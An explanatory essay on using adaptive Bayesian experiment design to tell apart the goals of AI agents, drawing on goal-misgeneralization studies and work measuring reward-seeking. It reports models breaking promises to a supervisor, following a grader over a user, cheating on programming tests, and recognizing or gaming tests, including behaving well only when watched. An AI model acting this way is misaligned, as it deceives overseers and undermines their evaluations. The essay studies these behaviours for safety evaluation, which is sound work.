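BOSMOS was tested on simulated participants in three tasks: memory retention, sequential signal detection and risky choice. It was about as accurate as existing methods that need response probabilities, such as ordinary ADO. It was up to 100 times faster than other methods for simulator models, and in most of the case studies it cut computing time from an hour to less than a minute. This speed makes live experiments more feasible, but the tests included no human participants. They also assumed that experts or earlier studies had provided good priors, so they don't show how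 well the method works with misinformative ones.

Another option is to do the slow computation before the experiment by training a network to choose the questions. The network can then pick each question almost immediately during the experiment. According to the BOSMOS paper, nobody had applied this approach to model selection as of 2023.

### Adaptive experiments online

In *Active Inference with People*, Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) combine existing software to run adaptive experiments online in real time. The experimenter writes a response model in Pyro, a Python library that automates approximate Bayesian calculations. PsyNet, another Python package, recruits participants and presents the questions, which can include text, images, audio or video.

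The method chooses each question by a score from active inference, a theory of perception and action in living things:

score = expected information gain + expected utility

If the experimenter has no preferences about the outcome, the utility is zero and the method is the same as ADO. The utility term can also represent drawbacks of a question, such as the time it takes. Suppose one question provides 0.20 bits and takes 60 seconds, while another provides 0.15 bits and takes 20 seconds. If the experimenter subtracts 0.002 bits for each second, the scores are 0.08 and 0.11, so the computer picks the quicker question.

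Gautheron and colleagues ran two experiments, in simulation and with a total of 200 people. One measured participants' ability by choosing test questions of suitable difficulty, and it needed 30 to 40 percent fewer questions than a fixed test. The other looked for the best of several treatments by assigning more people to those that seemed promising or uncertain, and it identified the best treatment up to three times as accurately as a fixed design. In both experiments, the method matched or outperformed specialized algorithms. These results are evidence that adaptive experiments can run quickly enough online, but not that the method would pick the right model, because neither experiment compared rival models of behavior.

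The paper also discusses evaluating the response model while the experiment is running. Online studies suit this well because the program can combine answers from many people. In the earlier example of a missing true model, one person would have to answer the same question more than 70 times to reveal that the hyperbolic model fitted poorly. If 200 people with the same mismatch each answered it once, the gap between prediction and answers would be about three standard errors. The questions don't have to be identical, since the program can compare the total number of people who wait with the total the model predicted. A researcher who notices such a gap early can add another model before testing the remaining participants.

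## Telling apart the goals of an AI agent

An AI agent can take the participant's place in an ADO experiment, because the method only needs candidate explanations that predict responses, questions on which the predictions may differ, and the responses themselves. For an agent, the candidates are goal hypotheses, which are claims about what it is trying to bring about that are precise enough to predict its behavior. Developers have a practical reason to compare them, since an agent that did well in training may have been pursuing a different goal that coincided with the intended one, and it will keep pursuing that goal in situations where the two differ.

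| In a psychology experiment | With an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Cognitive model, such as hyperbolic discounting | Goal hypothesis, such as "it seeks the coin" |
| Parameters, such as a discount rate | Skill, and the agent's beliefs about its situation |
| Question, such as a pair of gambles | Test environment, such as a game level or a written task |
| Response | What the agent does, or how the test ends |
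| Response noise | Randomness in the agent's choice of actions or words, and chance events in the environment |

To predict how likely an outcome is, a researcher needs assumptions about the agent's skill as well as its goal. An agent that seeks a coin but can't jump will miss it as reliably as one that ignores coins. The researcher has to measure skill or average over its possible values, as with a person's discount rate.

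Response noise is simpler than in people, at least for a language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model gives every possible token a score, u, and then picks one at random, favoring high scores. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show that this rule is mathematically the same as a standard economic model of human choice. If the only possible answers are A and B, the probability of A is

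1/(1 + e^(−(u_A − u_B)/τ))

This is the logistic rule from the earlier sections, with 1/τ in place of s, where τ is a setting called the temperature. When the scores differ by 1, the model picks the higher-scoring answer 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent at 0.5. Researchers have to estimate how noisy people's choices are, but they can often set this part of the noise in a model.

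### A coin at the left-hand end

Suppose developers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Hypothesis A is that the agent seeks the coin, and hypothesis B is that it moves right. Both start with a probability of 0.5. All the numbers in this example are invented.

On a level like those in training, both hypotheses predict the same chance that the agent will get the coin, say 90 percent, so observing whether it does gives 0 bits of information about which hypothesis is correct.

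Now the researchers start the agent in the middle and put the coin at the left-hand end. A predicts an 80 percent chance of success. B predicts 10 percent, because the agent may reach the coin by accident. The average prediction is 45 percent, with an entropy of 0.99 bits. The separate predictions have entropies of 0.72 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.60, so one run of the level should yield about 0.40 bits of information about whether A or B is correct. A success multiplies the odds of A over B by 8, and a failure divides them by 4.5.

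A harder level on the left is a much worse test. If the obstacles lower A's predicted chance of success to 30 percent, while B's stays at 10 percent, the gain falls to about 0.05 bits. The two goals would still send the agent in opposite directions, but an agent that seeks the coin now usually dies before reaching it.

Suppose someone proposes hypothesis C, that the agent seeks anything yellow. The coin is yellow, so C also predicts 80 percent on the easier level. The researchers give each hypothesis a probability of one third and run that level five times, and the agent gets the coin every time. Five successes have a probability of 0.33 under either A or C, and 0.00001 under B. The probability of B falls to about 1 in 65,000, while A and C each rise to almost exactly 0.5. Without C on the list, the same five successes would have favored A over B by 32,768 to 1.

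Running this level again can't break the tie between A and C. ADO would switch to a level with a red coin at one end and a yellow gem at the other, if the researchers had included one among the candidates. If A predicts that the agent reaches the coin 80 percent of the time and C predicts 10 percent, that level yields 0.40 bits of information about which of the two is correct.

### Experiments with a moved coin

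The example simplifies a real experiment on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) in which a character starts at the far left and must get past deadly obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The researchers trained agents by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns reward, and rewarded them only for reaching the coin. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

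"Go right" described this behavior well but not perfectly. The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that could not see it would have, so the coin had some influence. The outcome also depended heavily on how varied the training levels were. Placing the coin at a random spot in just 2 percent of them made the agents much more likely to seek it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level went on to collect them wherever they were.

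As in the invented example, the first test left two possible goals tied. The agents might have been going right, or they might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, which the coin had always been next to. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. Agents reached it 114 times and passed through every time, which supports "go right". Most of those runs were unnecessary for this comparison. If an agent going right would pass through 90 percent of the time and one seeking the wall would do so 10 percent of the time, two passes are enough for odds of 81 to 1 in favor of going right.

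The same researchers also tested whether an agent had learned to pursue a color or a shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 mazes.

Langosco and colleagues designed these tests by working out where two goals would lead an agent to different places, which can be done by hand for two goals and a simple game. Doing the calculation by computer becomes useful when there are dozens of candidate goals or thousands of possible environments, or when an agent's limited skill hides a difference that seems obvious in theory.

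The researchers also wrote down the calculation for inferring a goal from a path through an environment:

P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) · P(goal)

They compared the goals with an alternative they call a device, which is a fixed rule of behavior with no goal. The device serves the same purpose as the coin-flip model in the 2013 gambling experiment, which identified a participant whom none of the theories described. In a small grid world, the calculated probability of having a goal was above 0.999 for an agent heading for the wrong square and 0.07 for an agent that had memorized a route and behaved randomly when started elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues warn that useful priors over goals are generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

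*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) suggests a different kind of test. If an agent acts in order to get the coin, it should change its behavior when it is certain to get the coin anyway. The standard CoinRun agent doesn't, so by this test it never intended to get the coin.

### Changing what a model believes

Researchers can't separate the two goals from the first section as easily as they can move a coin. Those goals are doing the task well and getting the approval of the grader, the automated process that scores a model's work in training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by keeping the task the same and changing what the model believes about the grader. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies the safety of AI models.

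The method has four steps:

1. Write thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that describe what the grader rewards and what another authority prefers. In one version, the grader rewards one kind of behavior and the company's leadership prefers the opposite.
2. Write a second set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same task and measure how often each does what the grader supposedly rewards.

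The documents include an opposing authority because early trials, which covered only one authority, could not separate two explanations for a model's behavior. A model that learned that the grader likes a certain style of code might adopt that style to please the grader, or because it inferred that users like it too. If the documents give the grader and the users opposite preferences, only the first explanation predicts a shift towards the grader's preference.

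In one test, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it then needs to complete its coding task. The researchers tested two checkpoints (saved copies) of OpenAI's o3 model, one from early in training and one from late in training. This training run focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds | Bits per run |
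|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2.1 | 0.02 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 | 0.50 |

The last column, calculated from the published percentages, shows how much can be learned from a single run about which documents a copy had read. This amount rises by a factor of more than 20 between the two checkpoints. The late checkpoint already broke promises at close to the 87 percent rate before the extra training, so the large change came from the copy that believed honesty would be rewarded.

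Højmark and colleagues ran a broader test on harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four checkpoints, one for each combination of three style features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader's side grew during training, while preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little.

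As in simulations of ADO, the researchers also checked the method on subjects with a known answer. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, the users and the leadership respectively. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right authority for all three. On three other tests, the version trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly. Højmark and colleagues attribute this mainly to weak training of that version and the original model's lean towards the grader. They may be right, but a researcher who didn't know how the model had been trained would have drawn the wrong conclusion from those tests.

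A second check used models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on programming tests. The average shift towards the grader rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that the training instilled cheating less strongly in this model.

These experiments cannot tell one pair of goals apart. A model might value the grader's approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid modification and so protect some other goal. In either case, the model would do what the grader rewards as long as a grader is present. Distinguishing the two goals requires a situation in which the model believes that approval no longer protects any other goal.

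### Language models choosing between gambles and delays

Other researchers have given language models the kinds of choices psychologists give people and compared the answers with the same formulas. The results depend heavily on the model and on how researchers ask the questions.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) tested 20 language models and 360 people on three pairs of gambles, presented in many ways. The leading models with training in mathematical reasoning behaved much like a chooser who maximizes the average payoff, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. For conversational models, the correlation was below 0.5. Neither kind closely resembled people, since the highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42.

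Buchanan and Foster found that all twelve of their models were risk averse, to different degrees. The contrast with the reasoning models may come from the task. Buchanan and Foster had each model answer with a single token when choosing between investments, so it could not write out calculations, while Ge and colleagues allowed answers of up to 1,024 tokens.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), prospect theory fitted best for eight of nine models, but the models showed little sign of loss aversion, the human tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. The estimated weight on losses ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with roughly 2 in people. This needn't contradict the finding about reasoning models, because prospect theory with a loss weight near 1 and little distortion of probabilities predicts almost the same choices as maximizing the average payoff.

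The questions in the study by Ge and colleagues also cannot separate some parameters. They fitted two versions of prospect theory to the human choices, and both fitted about equally well. In the first, the exponent on money was 0.04 and the probability-weighting parameter γ was 0.13, which describes people who are extremely averse to risk. In the second, the values were 0.87 and 0.79, close to those of most of the language models. The first version has separate parameters for loss aversion and consistency of choice, but when a question involves only losses, raising either has the same effect on the answers. Questions that mix gains and losses could separate these two parameters, which is a reason for an adaptive design to include them.

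The theories of human choice may also all fail to describe an AI agent. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that neither expected utility nor cumulative prospect theory captures the choices of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small Google model. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that a hyperbolic curve fits GPT-4o's choices involving delays better than an exponential one. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) raises the possibility that functions quite different from those made for people describe AI agents better.

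An agent may also prefer one hypothetical outcome to another without having it as a goal. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to models' stated choices between outcomes, and these utilities predicted more than 85 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. It then gave the models competitive tasks in which winning would fund an outcome they had ranked high or one they had ranked low, and compared the quality of the work. As the title indicates, the preferences did not carry over well into effort. Researchers who want to know what an agent will work towards should therefore test it on tasks, even though asking it to choose between outcomes is easier.

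### How close existing research comes to ADO

No published study appears to have used mutual information to choose tests of a trained AI system's goals. Several lines of research have developed most of the components this would require.

The mathematics is most developed in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behavior. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses expected information gain to decide where a demonstration should start. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a lower bound on the information gained by watching an expert in a situation where the learner's current policy may well be making a serious mistake. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) uses the same one-step-ahead criterion as ADO, choosing whole environments by their mutual information with the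 weights of a reward function. This work, though, aims to learn what a human demonstrator or designer wants so that a machine can pursue it.

The formulas don't require a human demonstrator, so a researcher could use a trained agent instead. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) would be another starting point. It also selects environments, but based on how badly the learner might do in the worst case with the reward function it has inferred.

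*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2016 proof by Amin and Singh that, in principle, an observer who is free to design environments can identify an agent's goal from its behavior. The proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, that it generalizes perfectly to new environments, and that the observer sees everything. Even then, behavior can't reveal some differences in rewards. For example, doubling every reward never changes what an optimal agent does.

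Studies of goal recognition address a similar problem. In *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* (2025), an observer reduces its uncertainty about another agent's goal by acting to gather better observations. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) instead changes the environment so that people pursuing different goals diverge early. In a test with 200 online workers, those with different goals had no actions in common in the best quarter of the redesigned environments.

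The most closely related work is *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design*, by Dubey, Rubavicius and colleagues (2026). They choose environments by expected information gain and infer hidden properties of simulated agents from their behavior. Each environment is a branching tree of hidden rewards, and an agent loses 1 point for each reward it reveals before picking a path. The inferred properties are how many steps ahead the agent plans and how many revealed rewards it can remember. These are aspects of skill, so the method could supply the skill measurements that a test of goals needs. They also found that no single environment was best for every purpose.

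Researchers have used selective questioning on language models too, for other purposes:

- *Raising the Bar* (2024) measures how far a model's answers conform to human values, and picks each question by Fisher information, a measure of how precisely an answer would pin down a single number.
- Duan, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *AdAEM*, generate questions that bring out differences in values between models, and produced 12,310 of them for a comparison of 16 models.
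- *Utility Engineering* asks next about pairs of outcomes that seem nearly equal in value and that it has seldom compared before.

*Forty Questions* (2026) gives the best indication of how much such selection helps with AI subjects. It identifies which language model is answering from one-word replies. With two answers to each question, its method was correct 81.1 percent of the time using ten selected questions and 67.5 percent using ten random ones. Matching the ten selected questions took about fifteen random ones, so selection reduced the number of questions needed by about a third. The advantage shrank to 4 percentage points with 25 questions. It may also be smaller for models outside the set used to choose the questions.

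### Copies, resets and subjects with known goals

An AI agent is in several respects a better subject than a student. The experimenter can reset it before every test, so it doesn't get tired or learn from earlier questions, and it can't refuse a good offer in the hope of a better one later. Identical copies can each take a different test from the same starting point, so the experimenter doesn't have to treat different people as one subject, as happened with five people in the 2009 memory experiment.

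Buchanan and Foster point out that if a model's weights are public, the researcher can read the scores for the possible answers from a single pass through the model. These scores give the exact probability of each answer, so the question doesn't need to be repeated. Estimating the same probabilities for a person would take hundreds of repetitions.

Researchers can also train AI agents to have known goals. Psychologists can run recovery tests only on simulated responses, because nobody knows a real person's true formula. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have preset attitudes to risk, and its choices matched the targets closely. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b, each with a different authority to please, served the same purpose. A recovery test on such agents is more realistic than one on simulated responses. However, a goal added by brief extra training may be shallower than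 one developed over a long training run, a concern Højmark and colleagues raise about their own versions.

Running more tests can't distinguish goals that agree on all of them, so someone still has to find tests on which the goals differ. Reducing the number of tests is often less important, since a researcher who can run 10,000 levels overnight hardly cares whether 10 would have been enough. It matters more when tests are harder to run. Højmark and colleagues had to train 144 copies of o3 checkpoints for the style tests alone, and a single long task for an autonomous agent can be expensive.

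### Goals that nobody listed

Psychologists who study forgetting can take candidate formulas from the literature, but nobody has such a list for the goals of a trained agent. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that an authority they left out, such as OpenAI's published rules for its models, might influence o3 more than the grader does. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on reward alone overlooks similar motivations that are at least about as plausible. Such omissions can create false confidence, as in the invented coin example, where leaving out the yellow-object hypothesis turned a tie into near certainty.

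An agent's training history can help fill the list of candidate goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how agents trained on more than 100 sequences of tasks behaved in more than 250 new environments. Salient features of the environment drove what the agents pursued, and goals from early in training could persist and shape later ones. Brown and Young's method predicts an agent's behavior in new environments from its training with good accuracy. Such predictions could provide both candidate goals and the prior probabilities that Langosco and colleagues found hard to define.

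AI systems can also propose the candidates. In *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026), language models suggest hypotheses about how people interpret a speaker, turn each one into a program, and compare it with those already in the set. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) assigns two AI agents to rival theories and has each design an experiment whose results its own theory would predict and the other would not. Both systems study human psychology, but researchers could apply the procedure to an AI agent's goals with few changes. This would produce a longer list of candidates, but the true goal might still be missing, so a researcher should also keep the alternative that the agent has no goal, and check that the winning hypothesis fits the data well and not just better than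 the others.

### When the assumed skill is wrong

In the coin example, the researchers assumed that an agent that seeks the coin would reach it 80 percent of the time. Suppose the agent does seek the coin, but has rarely had to run left and so reaches it only 30 percent of the time. Three successes in ten levels would then favor "goes right" by 73 to 1. This is another form of the misinformative prior described in the earlier section, and testing more levels makes the error worse.

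The real CoinRun agents show that a success rate can be weak evidence of both skill and goals. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a trained agent with a baseline that picked at random among three rightward moves. The trained agent did only 3.63 percent better, and the study suggests that it may have learned only to avoid monsters and lava.

The obvious remedy is to measure skill first, and researchers already have adaptive tools for this. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates a language model's ability by repeatedly choosing the most informative question given the current estimate. As training proceeds, the best questions shift from very easy to very difficult. But an agent's skill at running left can't be measured on levels where the coin is on the right. A second agent, trained with coins in random places, could be used to estimate how hard each level with the coin on the left is.

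A cheaper improvement is to record more than success or failure. Langosco and colleagues distinguished agents that died or got stuck from agents that missed the coin and reached the end of the level. The first is a failure of skill and the second a sign of a different goal. On the hard level in the invented example, suppose the two hypotheses predict these endings:

| Ending | Seeks the coin | Goes right |
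|---|---|---|
| Gets the coin | 30% | 10% |
| Reaches the right-hand end | 5% | 60% |
| Dies or gets stuck | 65% | 30% |

The level yields 0.28 bits of information if the researcher records where the agent went, compared with 0.05 if the researcher only notes whether it got the coin.

Refusals should also be analyzed as data. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) excluded Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro because it often declined to make decisions in military scenarios. If one goal makes refusal more likely than another does, discarding refusals loses evidence about the agent's goal and can bias what is inferred from the remaining choices.

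### A thousand runs may count as forty

Repeating an identical prompt only shows how the model responds to that prompt. Ge and colleagues asked each question ten times and found that asking fifty times changed the results little. Stopping at ten saves money, since the extra forty answers added almost no information about the model's attitude to risk.

An analysis that counts every run as independent can overstate the evidence. Suppose researchers run an agent 50 times on each of 20 levels, and half of the variance in the outcomes comes from differences between levels. The 1,000 runs then provide about as much information on the agent's general behavior as 39 independent ones. Running an agent on a new level is usually no harder than repeating an old one, so the experimenter should use more levels and repeat each one fewer times.

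Two other kinds of dependence are harder to remove. All copies of a model come from one training run, and a second run of the same procedure might have produced a different goal. Langosco and colleagues saw the same behavior across several training runs, whereas the trend in o3 comes from one. An agent's goal may also change while it works. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues) studies how agents that operate for long periods can gradually move away from their original objective. Resetting the agent before each short test hides this drift, so a researcher who cares about long tasks has to include some in the tests.

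### Wording as part of the question

A model can give different answers to two questions that mean the same thing. The conversational models that Ge and colleagues tested often changed their choice when the two gambles swapped places, or when the researchers described the same gamble as a loss instead of a gain. The reasoning models were much more consistent. Buchanan and Foster found that adding a third option that was worse in every respect could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, so the effect was visible only when two options were nearly equal.

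The order of the options matters especially for adaptive methods, which tend to select questions near the point of indifference because these are often the most informative. A language model's answers to those questions may change when the options are reordered.

*Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) compares choices when probabilities are given as numbers and as words, and concludes that researchers should treat wording as part of the experimental setting. They can write each question in many ways, draw one at random for every run, and record which one the model was given. Suppose half of the wordings of a text version of the coin test confuse the agent, so that both goals predict success 50 percent of the time. Accounting for wording in the analysis, rather than ignoring it, raises the information gained per run from 0.09 to 0.20 bits and lets researchers drop the confusing half.

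### Tests that the model recognizes

People in psychology experiments know they are being studied, but an AI agent may work this out for itself and behave differently as a result. Højmark and colleagues saw this when they stated the grader's preference in the prompt. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Another treated the stated preference as a trap. Both models looked loyal to users or to the company, but for reasons that had little to do with loyalty. A model may also follow a grader's preference over the user's request. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the same work, describes a user asking a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of data mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

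ADO could make an agent more likely to recognize that it is being tested. ADO favors situations where rival goals lead to clearly different actions, and these can be rare in ordinary use. For example, a coding task that can only be finished by breaking a promise looks like a test. The experimenter can limit ADO to realistic environments, but each run then gives fewer bits of information about the agent's goals.

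Training the belief into the model is a stronger remedy, since the prompt then contains nothing suspicious. Højmark and colleagues searched all their transcripts and found no clear case of a model doubting the beliefs they had given it. They are less sure about future models, which might notice the change to their beliefs. A negative result would also be hard to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust the training documents many times before the method worked reliably, and models didn't always recall the new beliefs in complex tasks.

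One possible hypothesis is that an agent behaves well only when it suspects a test. This predicts worse behavior in situations that look real, so environments that vary in how much they resemble a test can provide evidence about it. But an agent that recognizes and passes every test will act exactly like an agent with the intended goal, so every environment yields 0 bits for distinguishing the two if behavior is the only response measured. Measurements from inside the model could add another kind of response. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.
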